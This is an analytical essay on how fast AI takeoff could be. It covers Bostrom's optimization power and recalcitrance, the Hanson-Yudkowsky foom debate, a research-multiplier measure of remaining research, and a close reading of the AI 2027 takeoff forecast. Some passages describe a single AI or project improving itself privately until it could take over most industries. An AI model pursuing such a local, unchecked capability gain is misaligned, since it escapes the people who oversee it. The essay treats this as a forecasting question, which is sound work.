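# How fast AI takeoff could be, and what a forecast of long, rapid AI progress implies about the difficulty of superintelligence

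## Takeoff, seed AI and the two things that set the speed

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Its speed is measured by how much calendar time this takes, which might be an afternoon, five years, or most of a century. Takeoff starts with a *seed AI*, an AI good enough at AI research to drive its own further improvement. It ends with *superintelligence*, an AI much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task.

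People care about the length of this period mostly because it limits what anybody can do during it. Governments would have time to pass laws, notice the mistakes in them and pass better ones if the period lasted twenty years, but not if it lasted a weekend.

Most arguments about the length of takeoff depend on how much AI helps with AI research. The *research multiplier*, written *m*, is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. If people and AI systems together make as much progress in one year as the people would have made alone in five, then *m* is 5.

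Takeoff concerns what AI can do, and its economic impact can follow a different timeline. A laboratory could have a system that outperforms every living scientist before GDP shows any change, because hospitals still have to buy the system, regulators have to approve its drugs, and somebody has to build the factories it designs. Conversely, a middling AI that is cheap and used in every office could raise output a great deal without coming near superintelligence. Two forecasters who seem to disagree by a decade are sometimes just predicting different things, one capability and the other economic impact.

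Smoothness is also separate from speed. If some measure of AI ability doubles every week, its curve has no jumps, but after a year the measure has grown more than four quadrillion times. If instead one clever idea doubles the measure overnight and then nothing happens for ten years, the curve has a jump but progress is slow. So when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI progress will be gradual, his claim is compatible with very fast progress.

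### Bostrom's relation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the usual way of taking the speed apart in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises the relevant chapter. Bostrom sorts takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Many people now call a takeoff of a few years "slow", which on his scheme is moderate, so it is safer to ask for the number of years than for the adjective. He then writes the speed as a fraction:

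rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort put into making the system smarter, by human programmers or by the system itself. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of effort needed for each unit of improvement. The system's intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

In her step-by-step outline of Bostrom's argument, Grace correctly marks this line as true by definition, so no observation could refute it. The line is useful because it makes anyone who predicts a fast takeoff specify whether their prediction rests on the numerator or the denominator.

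An example with invented units shows why that matters. A field puts in 100 units of effort a year, and each point of improvement costs 50 units, so it gains 2 points a year. Superintelligence is 100 points away. At this pace the field gets there in fifty years. Then something makes progress ten times faster, and the journey takes five. There is more than one way for that to happen:

| What changed | Effort per year | Cost per point | Points per year | Years to cross | Total effort |
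|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Ten times the effort | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 5,000 |
| A tenth of the resistance | 100 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 500 |
| A hundred times the effort, ten times the resistance | 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 5 | 50,000 |

The last three rows take the same amount of time, but the total effort differs by a factor of a hundred between the easiest case and the hardest. Total effort is the effort per point times the number of points, regardless of speed. So we can't infer difficulty from speed without also knowing how much effort went in.

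The research multiplier supplies part of what is missing. It compares two rates of progress at the same point on the climb, one with AI help and one without:

m = (O with AI / R) / (O humans alone / R) = O with AI / O humans alone

Recalcitrance is the same in both rates, so it cancels, and the multiplier measures only how much effective effort AI adds. A forecaster can therefore expect a very large multiplier while holding any view about how hard the next step is. Progress need not speed up from one year to the next. If AI multiplies effort by ten while each further point comes to require ten times as much effort, the field moves as fast as it did before AI began to help.

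The fraction has two weaknesses. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so the "points" above are made up. The division between optimization power and recalcitrance is also partly a matter of convention. If a thousand copies of an AI researcher get in one another's way and achieve only what fifty would, an analyst could say that optimization power rose fiftyfold, or that it rose a thousandfold and recalcitrance rose too. Both descriptions fit the observed speed, but they suggest different things about how hard the problem was.

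### From Good to the foom debate

The idea of a takeoff is much older than the terms now used for it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that machines, once they began to think, would probably soon outstrip human powers. It also reports that the British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind a takeoff in 1959. His best-known statement of it is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most people date to 1965. The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than humans could, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

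The argument needs a repeated step that Good left implicit. The philosopher Toby Ord spells it out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. Ord calls this *recursive self-improvement*, a term he also applies to the early period in which humans still do nearly all the work.

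Good doesn't say in the passage how long each redesign takes, though. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the entire series fits within two years. If each instead takes twice as long as the one before, the first ten take 1,023 years. Every machine in the second series is still smarter than the last, as Good said it would be, but progress is too slow to call an explosion. He gave a reason to expect optimization power to rise but didn't address recalcitrance.

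In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast takeoff would be in a long exchange of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a local increase in capability that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The result would be something far smarter than anything else around, able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He based his case partly on how growth curves behave when a system's output feeds back into its own improvement.

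He was less committed to the timescale than the definition suggests. Later in the debate he wrote that his core argument would still hold if the foom took two years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a range of a few hours to a few years for the process he describes, depending on where you start counting.

Yudkowsky says most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local", the claim that a single AI project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can take over most industries. He granted that with gains that large, even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor. But he asked what would convince anyone that UberTool had even that chance, and why the same story should be more believable about an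 AI. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build tools for building better tools and showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because a few key insights rarely make a tool effective. It also takes thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He put the chance of one hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

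Engelbart is only one case, and Yudkowsky replied that a better mouse does not change its user's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own algorithms improves the system making the improvements. This distinction is fair, but it concerns how strong the feedback is and leaves open how many small insights each cycle requires.

Yudkowsky's summary suggests that Hanson objected only to "local", but in a closing post Hanson objected to the speed as well. He guessed that going from unimportant to able to take over the world within a week would mean growth of twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, far more than most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right, because he had in mind some years to reach a critical point and then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI had advanced nanotechnology. Hanson explained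 that he meant total capacity to do things, "something like economic product". So they were partly disagreeing about what to measure, and forecasts still confuse capability with economic weight in the same way.

Bostrom's later fraction clarifies the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky believed that machine effort would feed back on itself, which is a claim about optimization power. He also believed that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, which a few deep insights could supply, and that is a claim about recalcitrance. Hanson doubted each claim separately. The word "foom" covers both, so a reader can easily accept one because of evidence for the other.

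### Which half carries the argument

Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. He thought recalcitrance might be low because the last missing insight could arrive when everything else was already in place, a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, or its owners could buy it more hardware. He expected optimization power to rise because success attracts money and people, and to rise faster after *crossover*, his term for the point past which the system does most of the work of improving itself.

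In her comments on the chapter, Grace said she thought the case was weak. Reading the internet and buying more hardware would each give a one-off gain, and developers would probably have used up both on the way to human-level AI. Fast growth in hardware helps every software project, not just AI. She concluded that the case for fast growth has to rest on a huge increase in optimization power, and she thought Bostrom intended it that way.

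Events have supported her view on the reading material, at least. Language models begin their training by reading much of the web, and did so even when they were far worse than people at almost everything. This counts against one commenter's suggestion that AIs below human level might be unable to read at all, and so unable to use the material until late in their development.

She was not satisfied with the remaining half either. People often put more effort into promising projects, yet none of these projects comes to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needs to improve. To show how far away crossover can be, she imagined Google making its search 10% faster. If employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the change saves them 0.05% of their time, and Google's next round of improvements arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too weak to notice. It would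 be strong only if the tool did most of an employee's work, as a seed AI would.

Grace also checked whether more effort reliably speeds up progress. She looked at renewable energy, where funding in the OECD countries rose steeply around the start of the 1980s, and found surprisingly little relation between funding and measures of technical progress. Some of those measures followed an almost straight line through the surge. She offered this as only one example, but it counts against equating spending with progress. She argued that the chapter had not established Bostrom's conclusion, not that the conclusion was false.

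On her reading, recalcitrance is the quantity that forecasters of takeoff can most easily overlook. They often say how much they expect AI to speed up research, but less often how much research they think remains. A forecast that gives both a multiplier and a date implies an estimate of the remaining research. For example, someone who expects a seed AI to make software progress fifty times faster, but still expects superintelligence to take several years, must think that a great deal of research remains.

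## The inference from years of rapid progress to a hard problem

The argument from a high research multiplier and a late date for superintelligence to a hard problem has three premises:

1. The research multiplier will be *m*.
2. This will last for *T* years.
3. Superintelligence will not arrive before the *T* years are over.

If all of these hold, a great deal of research lies between the starting point and superintelligence. The natural unit for it is *human-only time*, which is how long human researchers would need to cross the gap without AI help and with fixed computing power. The *research total*, or *D*, is all the research needed, measured in this unit. If the multiplier *m* stays constant for *T* years, D is at least *m* × *T*. For example, ten years at 10x implies at least 100 years of human-only time.

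Deep learning had its breakthrough in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In the fourteen years since, AI has gone from labelling photographs to writing software. A century of human-only research would last about seven times as long. The comparison is rough, because computing power grew enormously after 2012 but is assumed to stay fixed during the human-only century. That century might well achieve less than seven repeats of the deep-learning era, but it would still be a lot of research.

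The multiplier will probably change from year to year, in which case D is the sum of *m* over the calendar time taken. To see why, let A stand for the quality of AI software and h(A) for the speed at which humans alone would improve it from that level. Each small gain, dA, would take humans dA / h(A) years. Toby Ord adds up the same kind of fraction in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to find when a self-improving AI reaches a given level. With AI help the field moves at *m* × h(A), so in a short time dt it gains *m* × h(A) × dt. Dividing that gain by h(A) gives the human-only time it would have taken:

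D = ∫ dA / h(A) = ∫ m dt

The human speed cancels, so calculating D doesn't require an agreed unit of intelligence, as using Bostrom's fraction would. The problem also doesn't have to stay equally hard throughout. If human researchers would progress much more slowly near the end, then 100 years of human-only time includes that slower period and doesn't mean 100 years at today's pace.

If the multiplier is 2 in the first year, 5 in the second, 20 in the third and 100 in the fourth, and superintelligence arrives at the end of the fourth year, then D is 127 years, of which 100 come from the final year. If superintelligence arrived six months sooner, D would be 77 years. When the multiplier climbs this steeply, an estimate of D depends mostly on the last few months before superintelligence, which are the months forecasters know least about.

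In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes draws much the same inference from the views of people who expect today's large language models to develop into superintelligence, though he disagrees with them. In Bostrom's terms, he says, they assume that recalcitrance is high and rising steeply, but still predict a sharp takeoff because they expect optimization power to be higher still and to rise even more steeply. Byrnes finds the amount of research this implies implausible. He expects a different kind of AI to replace language models, and for that kind he guesses a gap of 0–30 person-years of research, compared with the millions he attributes to *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast from 2025.

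### Running it backwards

Suppose the gap is only 30 person-years and 1,000 researchers can share the work perfectly. Each of them then has 0.03 years of work, so they close the gap in about 11 days.

Researchers never share work perfectly. The growth models that Ord reviews allow for a *stepping-on-toes effect*, in which doubling the number of people working at once less than doubles their output, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. If output rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, a thousand researchers would do the work of about 32, and would finish 30 person-years of work in a little over eleven months. This is still quick, although it is about thirty times slower than if they shared the work perfectly.

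So anyone who thinks the gap is small should expect a quick takeoff once the right system exists, unless something other than research delays it. Byrnes accepts this. His high estimate is two years of calendar time, and at the low end he can imagine a single training run crossing the whole gap within a week. He reaches these estimates without assuming any increase in AI research effort.

"Small" has to mean that little research is needed, counting the dead ends. In *Double Cruxing the AI Foom debate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agilecaveman (2018) points out that a change that takes few lines of code may still be very hard to find. If human researchers find one 50% improvement every few months, and AI researchers find such improvements 50% faster, the takeoff is still fairly slow, even though no humans take part in it. Someone who believes that superintelligence is one neat trick away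 therefore also needs a view on how long people will search for the trick before they can conclude anything about D.

### Where the gap begins and ends

People use "the gap" to mean the distance from today to seed AI, from seed AI to superintelligence, or both together. Only the distance from seed AI to superintelligence is informative about takeoff. Suppose AI triples the human-only pace of research for eight years, becomes a seed AI, and then raises the pace to 20 times the human-only rate for one year, until superintelligence arrives. Humans working without AI would need 44 years to do the same research, including 20 for the part done during takeoff. In this case, a forecast of "nine years, even with AI helping" would mostly cover the eight years before seed AI.

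Byrnes is an extreme case. He guesses that human-level AI is 5–25 years away, and he insists that building it from scratch will be hard. But he expects nearly all of the work to come before the new kind of AI does anything impressive, and almost none between then and superintelligence. A forecast can therefore put superintelligence many years away and still leave a tiny gap between the first impressive results and superintelligence.

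His view also shows how much D depends on which system it is measured from. Suppose he is right that language models can never become superintelligent, but they turn out to be seed AIs and speed up software research tenfold for ten years before anybody finds the other approach. (Byrnes expects them to remain a handy tool, like a search engine.) D would be 100 years if measured from the first seed AI to superintelligence, but it might be a few person-years if measured from the first impressive version of the new approach. Reporting either number without its starting point would mislead readers who assumed the other starting point.

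The far end of the gap is just as much of a problem, because research can continue past superintelligence. Forethought's newsletter on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that "a century in a decade" of technological progress looks likely even on conservative assumptions. That equals ten years of progress at 10x speed, so a reader might conclude that Forethought thinks superintelligence is a hundred years of research away.

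It would be a mistake to infer from a forecast of a century of progress in a decade that superintelligence is a hard problem. The forecast covers all technology, from medicine to rockets, and AI software is only part of that. It also doesn't place superintelligence at the end of the decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say it is fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers within the coming years. They expect the collective research ability of AI systems to keep growing by many orders of magnitude after that. Much of the progress they forecast could therefore happen after superintelligence arrives.

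In the ten-year example, if superintelligence arrives after two years, crossing the gap takes the equivalent of 20 years of human-only research. The other 80 years' worth of research happens after superintelligence arrives. Only the years before superintelligence count towards D, so a forecast of long, rapid progress implies a hard problem only if the forecaster also predicts that superintelligence will arrive late in that period.

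Definitions of an intelligence explosion usually leave open whether it would reach superintelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines one as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. Five years of progress in six months would qualify. That would be enough to reach superintelligence if it were four years of progress away. If it were 500 years away, the explosion would cover 1% of the distance, and whether it went much further would depend on how the multiplier on the rate of progress changed afterward.

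### How far to trust the multiplier

An error in the multiplier changes D by the same factor. If a forecaster expects AI to speed up research tenfold but it only triples the pace, ten years contain 30 years of human-only research instead of 100.

We can check a claimed multiplier by asking how much of the work humans were doing just before AI took over. agilecaveman considers this the main crux of the takeoff debate and imagines two laboratories. In one, a couple of researchers start very complicated programs and check on them occasionally. In the other, a large staff spends its days inventing and debating ideas and running quick experiments, until a breakthrough in brain scanning lets everyone run as software at 100 times the speed.

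If humans account for 10% of the time a project takes, replacing them with something infinitely fast leaves the other 90%, so the project goes 1.11 times as fast. If humans account for 90%, it can go up to ten times as fast. The 1.11 figure might be too pessimistic, because a small human share can hold up everything else. agilecaveman mentions researchers with poor financial incentives, and insights in their blind spots. But a forecaster who predicts a tenfold speedup has to believe either that people now cause nearly all the delay, or that better judgement about what to try would remove much of the rest.

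It is also easy to mistake activity for progress. agilecaveman considers a case where 1% of plausible changes to a system are real improvements, and the tests pass all of these but also 3% of the rest. Out of 10,000 changes, the tests would pass 100 good ones and 297 bad ones. If a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good, the system gets worse. A laboratory that used AI to try ten times as many changes would report ten times as many "improvements" while its system got worse ten times as fast.

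Human researchers make this sort of mistake too, as agilecaveman says. Since the multiplier is a ratio, a flaw that holds back people and AI equally doesn't change it. But if AI's ability to produce ideas improves faster than its ability to judge them, any count of code written or experiments run will exaggerate the multiplier, and a forecaster who uses such a count will overestimate D.

### Years that research cannot shorten

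Superintelligence might take a long time for reasons other than the amount of research it requires. The blog post *The AI explosion might never happen* discusses a guess by Tom Davidson, who models takeoff, that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year. Davidson allowed that it could take longer, partly because software progress may have become much harder by then and partly because progress may run into a bottleneck. Either would produce the same long wait, but a bottleneck could do so even if little were left to discover.

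A bottleneck can mislead us, as a hypothetical project shows. Superintelligence requires ten rounds of work, and in each round researchers spend six months designing a system and then wait six months for an experiment that can't be sped up. Humans alone would need ten years. AI that designs systems a hundred times as fast cuts the design work from five years to eighteen days, but the waiting still takes five years. The whole project goes only about twice as fast, which is a research multiplier of about 2.

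A forecaster who mistook the hundredfold increase in design speed for the multiplier would multiply it by the five years and conclude that the gap equaled about 500 years of human-only time, when the correct figure is ten. Half of those ten years are spent waiting, so D can be larger than the amount of thinking a problem requires.

Hardware can have a similar effect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* contrasts better software, which developers can use for further research almost immediately, with better hardware, which usually takes years to manufacture and build. If superintelligence needed far more chips than exist, AI could do research at ten times the human pace for a decade and still not reach it. We would then learn that the gap is very large with computing power held fixed, though it might be small with enough factories.

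A late forecast may also reflect an expectation that people will choose to delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has proposed delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Somebody who expected governments to adopt the proposal could forecast superintelligence in 2040 while thinking that a determined laboratory could build it in a year. Byrnes notes that a training run could in principle last almost any length of time, if one person did the arithmetic on an abacus, but he thinks that deliberate caution would realistically add months, not years, to the takeoff he expects.

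Summing *m* over time gives the correct D even with deliberate delays, as long as *m* is the actual speed of research. If ten calendar years include a six-year halt and research runs at 10x for the other four, D is 40. It would be a mistake to apply the multiplier that AI could have provided to years when nobody was using it.

A forecaster still can't blame unspecified delays. Byrnes argues that anyone who predicts a smooth, gradual takeoff needs a specific rate-limiter that would let the AI do impressive things yet keep it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one for the kind of AI he has in mind. Other people can think of several for language models, but his demand is fair. Someone who expects a high multiplier and a long wait, but denies that much research remains, should be able to explain what would take so long.

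### Forecasts that average over difficulty

So far the forecaster has had a single estimate of the problem's difficulty. Real forecasters are usually unsure how difficult it is, and this uncertainty weakens the inference.

Suppose AI will certainly speed up research tenfold, but nobody knows how big the gap is. If it is 5 years of human-only time, it closes in six months. If it is 500 years, it closes in fifty. A forecaster who gives these equal odds has an average wait of about 25 years, and multiplying by ten gives a D of about 250 years. That is the forecaster's correct average D, but it would be wrong to infer that they think the problem is moderately hard. They think it is either quite easy or extremely hard, and they are certain that the gap is not 250 years.

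The problem is worse when the multiplier is also uncertain, because high multipliers tend to go with short waits. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a fast world, with 100x for one year, and a slow world, with 2x for twenty years. D is 100 in the fast world and 40 in the slow one, for an average of 70. If an interviewer asked separately for the average multiplier and the average wait, the forecaster would answer 51 and 10.5 years. Their product is about 535, more than five times the D of either world. It is safer to calculate D within each scenario before averaging. Combining a multiplier from one survey question with a date from another is likely to attribute to people a belief that none of them hold.

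Published forecasts spread their probability over a wide range of sizes for a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A table in the paper puts the chance of compressing at least three years of progress into four months at about 40%, and at least ten years at about 10%.

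The years in them are also years of total progress at recent rates, which came from both software and growing computing power. In the explosion, all the progress would have to come from software. If software supplied half of recent progress, three such years of progress would take six years of human-only research. The years therefore need to be converted before they can be added to a D in human-only time.

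The spread can be far wider. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives an 80% interval of 2.4 years to a million years for the time humans alone would need to complete the final stretch to superintelligence. With an interval that wide, we can infer little from the central estimate about how hard the forecasters are confident the problem is.

Time would narrow the range, though. If AI were speeding up research tenfold, six months without superintelligence would rule out a gap of 5 years. The forecaster who began with even odds on 5 and 500 would then be left with 500, and would have to expect to wait nearly fifty more years.

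## Putting a number on the research: the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published a takeoff forecast with AI 2027 that estimated the research multiplier and the amount of research left to do. They assumed that a *superhuman coder* arrives in March 2027 and that nobody increases the computing power used for training after that. Their median estimate of the time from there to superintelligence is about one year.

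They divide the climb into three stages between four milestones:

| Milestone | What it can do | Research multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task in AI research, as well as the best human coder | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 1.5 to 10 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 2.3 to 380 |
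| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – | – |

The AI also has to be fast and use little computing power. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty AI agents for every human researcher it employs, and each agent finishes coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run.

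The human-only years assume a fixed number of researchers, who can't train any system with more computing power than the superhuman coder took.

The three stages add up to about 118 years of research, though adding medians is only roughly right, for a reason explained below. Counting the superhuman researcher as the seed AI, instead of the coder, lowers the total only to 114.

AI 2027 estimates that by the time AI first matches the median researcher at a leading company, the whole field will have done about ten years of research at the 2025 pace. It estimates that getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence will take nearly twelve times as much research.

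### Where the 4, 19 and 95 years come from

The 4 years come from guesses about what a superhuman coder would lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that it would already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25% chance that it would need only new training environments, which people could build in about two years. They give a 30% chance that the environments would need far more computing power, so people would first have to find more efficient algorithms, and a 30% chance of a real scientific obstacle, such as a learning method that needs too much data. They guess that each of the last two cases would take about five years, because the field overcame many similar barriers in the previous decade.

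The 19 years come from a formula. Suppose that every doubling of all the research done so far improves AI's research ability by the same factor. The field has done 10 years of research when AI matches the median company researcher, and 5 more years bring AI level with the best one, so the total has grown 1.5 times. By definition, the superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, counting in doublings of ability. The total therefore has to grow 1.5 times and then 1.5 times again:

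15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75, which is 18.75 years more than 15

The answer depends heavily on the 5-year estimate, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. If 1 year is used instead, the same formula gives 2.3 years for the next stage, and if 25 years is used, it gives 394. This range nearly matches the published interval of 2.3 to 380 years, so almost all the uncertainty about the next stage comes from uncertainty about the earlier one.

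Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 95 years by extending the formula again. They guess that superintelligence lies 1.5 more jumps of the same size beyond the superintelligent researcher, with an interval of 0.3 to 7.5 jumps. Putting the central values into the formula gives about 80 years, and the median of their simulation is 95. With 7.5 jumps, the central values already give about 15,000 years, and simulation runs that draw slow progress for the earlier stages take much longer. They think the million-year end of their interval is probably too high, although they find it conceivable that software progress would slow that much without any new hardware.

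So 114 of the 118 years come from repeatedly applying a growth rule to a guess of 5 years. Nobody listed the unsolved problems and estimated how long each would take. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they thought unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

Human-only time also becomes a strange unit at the highest levels of AI capability. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI would eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. For these discoveries, human-only time and the multiplier are both infinite. If superintelligence depends on even one such discovery, D is infinite, although AI might still reach superintelligence in a few months. A figure of 95 years therefore assumes that human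 researchers would eventually succeed on their own.

### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The forecasters therefore asked how a laboratory could use nearly free coding to get more out of its experiments, and multiplied their guesses together:

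- moving computing power to whichever project needs it most (1.5x to 3x)
- running smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x)
- wasting less computing power on bugs and doomed runs (1.2x to 2x)
- testing more things in each experiment (1.1x to 1.5x)
- a penalty because all the coders are copies with the same blind spots (0.8x to 1x)

The product is about 5.8, and they settled on 5.

The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They preferred two estimates that draw on surveys. In one, every human researcher works thirty times as fast on the same hardware, and so has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. After adjusting informal poll results downwards, they concluded that researchers with a tenth of their computing power would work at about 40% of their usual speed. Extending this to a thirtieth gives 22%, and 22%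 of thirty is about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having thirty times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because the copies would lack diversity, which gave 26.

The other estimate started from the answers five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave to questions about a similar scenario. Their answers averaged about 5x for AI progress overall. The forecasters doubled this to get the speed of software progress alone, adjusted for talent, and got 24x.

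The forecasters were surprised by how closely the two results, 26 and 24, agreed. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for talent. That factor comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 both depend on answers from the same eight people. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, to matter most once AI has taken over the engineering. The median survey answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the best person's taste as it would if they all had the median person's. A superintelligent researcher is two such jumps above the best human. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The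 forecasters' rule would raise it about another eighteenfold by superintelligence, but they expect diminishing returns, so they cut the increase to eightfold, which brings the multiplier to 2,000.

### From 118 years to about one

D is the sum of *m* over the calendar time taken. If *m* grows exponentially from m0 to m1 during a stage that lasts T years, then

D = T × (m1 − m0) / ln(m1/m0)

and so

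T = D × ln(m1/m0) / (m1 − m0)

| Stage | Human-only years | Multiplier | Average multiplier | Calendar years by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 98 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 842 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

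The formula gives a total of about 0.63 years, or seven and a half months. The median date for superintelligence in the published forecast is April 2028, thirteen months after the superhuman coder.

Part of the difference seems to come from how the multiplier climbs. The forecast's text describes an exponential rise over time, but the published stage lengths fit better if the multiplier rises exponentially with the share of the stage's research completed. The field then spends more time at low multipliers, because progress is slowest at the start of each stage. The stage length becomes T = D × (1/m0 − 1/m1) / ln(m1/m0), which gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years. The last two match the published medians, and the 15% chance of skipping the first stage lowers that stage's median to about 0.3 years.

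That still leaves a total of only about nine months. The rest of the difference arises because a stage can take decades but can't take less than zero time. Suppose each of three independent stages has a 60% chance of taking 2 months and a 40% chance of taking 20. The median for each stage is 2 months, so the medians add up to 6 months. But the chance that all three stages take 2 months is only about 22%, and the median total is 24 months. The effect is weaker in the forecast, where a slow early stage tends to go with a slow later one, but it still makes the median total longer than the sum of the medians.

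The largest part of the research takes the least calendar time, so the forecast is a poor guide to how hard the final stage is. If the 95 years were 950, D would rise from 118 years to 973, but superintelligence would arrive only a year or a year and a half later. Someone could therefore agree with every date in the forecast to within a couple of years and still disagree by a factor of eight about how difficult superintelligence is.

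Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch. Three of them estimated the stage from superhuman to superintelligent researcher, and they thought that less research remained than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but that it would take longer. Their median was 11.5 years of human-only research, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but they expected the stage to actually take one year, compared with 0.3. Dividing the first median by the second crudely suggests that AI would speed up research by an average factor of about 12 for FutureSearch and about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

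### A million person-years in a month

Steve Byrnes instead counted the research in person-years. In the AI 2027 scenario, 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher think at 57 times human speed in October 2027. That comes to 330,000 × 57 / 12, or about 1.6 million person-years of research in one month. A team of 100 people would need about 16,000 years to do as much work. In an online exchange with Lifland, Byrnes asked what all these copies were supposed to be doing each day.

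Lifland replied that the answer depends on how much less parallel work is worth than serial work. The copies outnumber a team of 100 people by 3,300 to 1. If they could share the work perfectly, they would match 100 people thinking 3,300 times as fast, but if they get in one another's way, they might only match 100 people thinking 50 times as fast. Lifland offered the 50 as an illustration. With the 57x speed included, the month would be worth 50 × 57 / 12, or roughly 250 years of the team's work. This *parallelization penalty* is close to taking the square root of the number of workers, like the stepping-on-toes example in the last section.

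He added that the copies would do 250 years of thinking with only one month's computing power for experiments, whereas a human team working for 250 years could run experiments the whole time. So he imagines some copies putting enormous effort into choosing each experiment well, running it quickly and interpreting it thoroughly. Others would pursue theoretical ideas that need little computing power, and much of that work would lead nowhere.

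Byrnes then asked whether he had overestimated the amount of thinking, since thinking and experiments might compete for the same chips. Lifland said he hadn't, because the scenario's figures for the number of AI copies and their speed already exclude the computing power set aside for experiments.

The same month can therefore have several very different sizes:

| Unit | October 2027 in the scenario | How it counts |
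|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 1.6 million | Adds up all the thinking, however badly it combines |
| Years of a 100-person team, sharing perfectly | 16,000 | Divides the person-years by 100 |
| Years of a 100-person team, with Lifland's penalty | About 250 | Allows for duplication, but not for scarce computing power |
| Human-only years | 2 to 21 | One month at a multiplier between 25 and 250 |

A human-only year is the progress the company's human staff would make in a year with a full year of the company's computing power. Person-years and team-years measure only labour, so a huge workforce with few chips can put in millions of person-years and make just ten human-only years of progress.

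So the 1.6 million isn't comparable with the 30 person-years or less that Byrnes expects for the kind of AI he thinks will replace language models. A fairer comparison starts from the 118 human-only years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply that the leading company in their scenario has about 1,700 human researchers. If they all worked for 118 years, they would put in about 200,000 person-years, far less than the scenario's copies put in but still more than 6,000 times Byrnes's upper figure.

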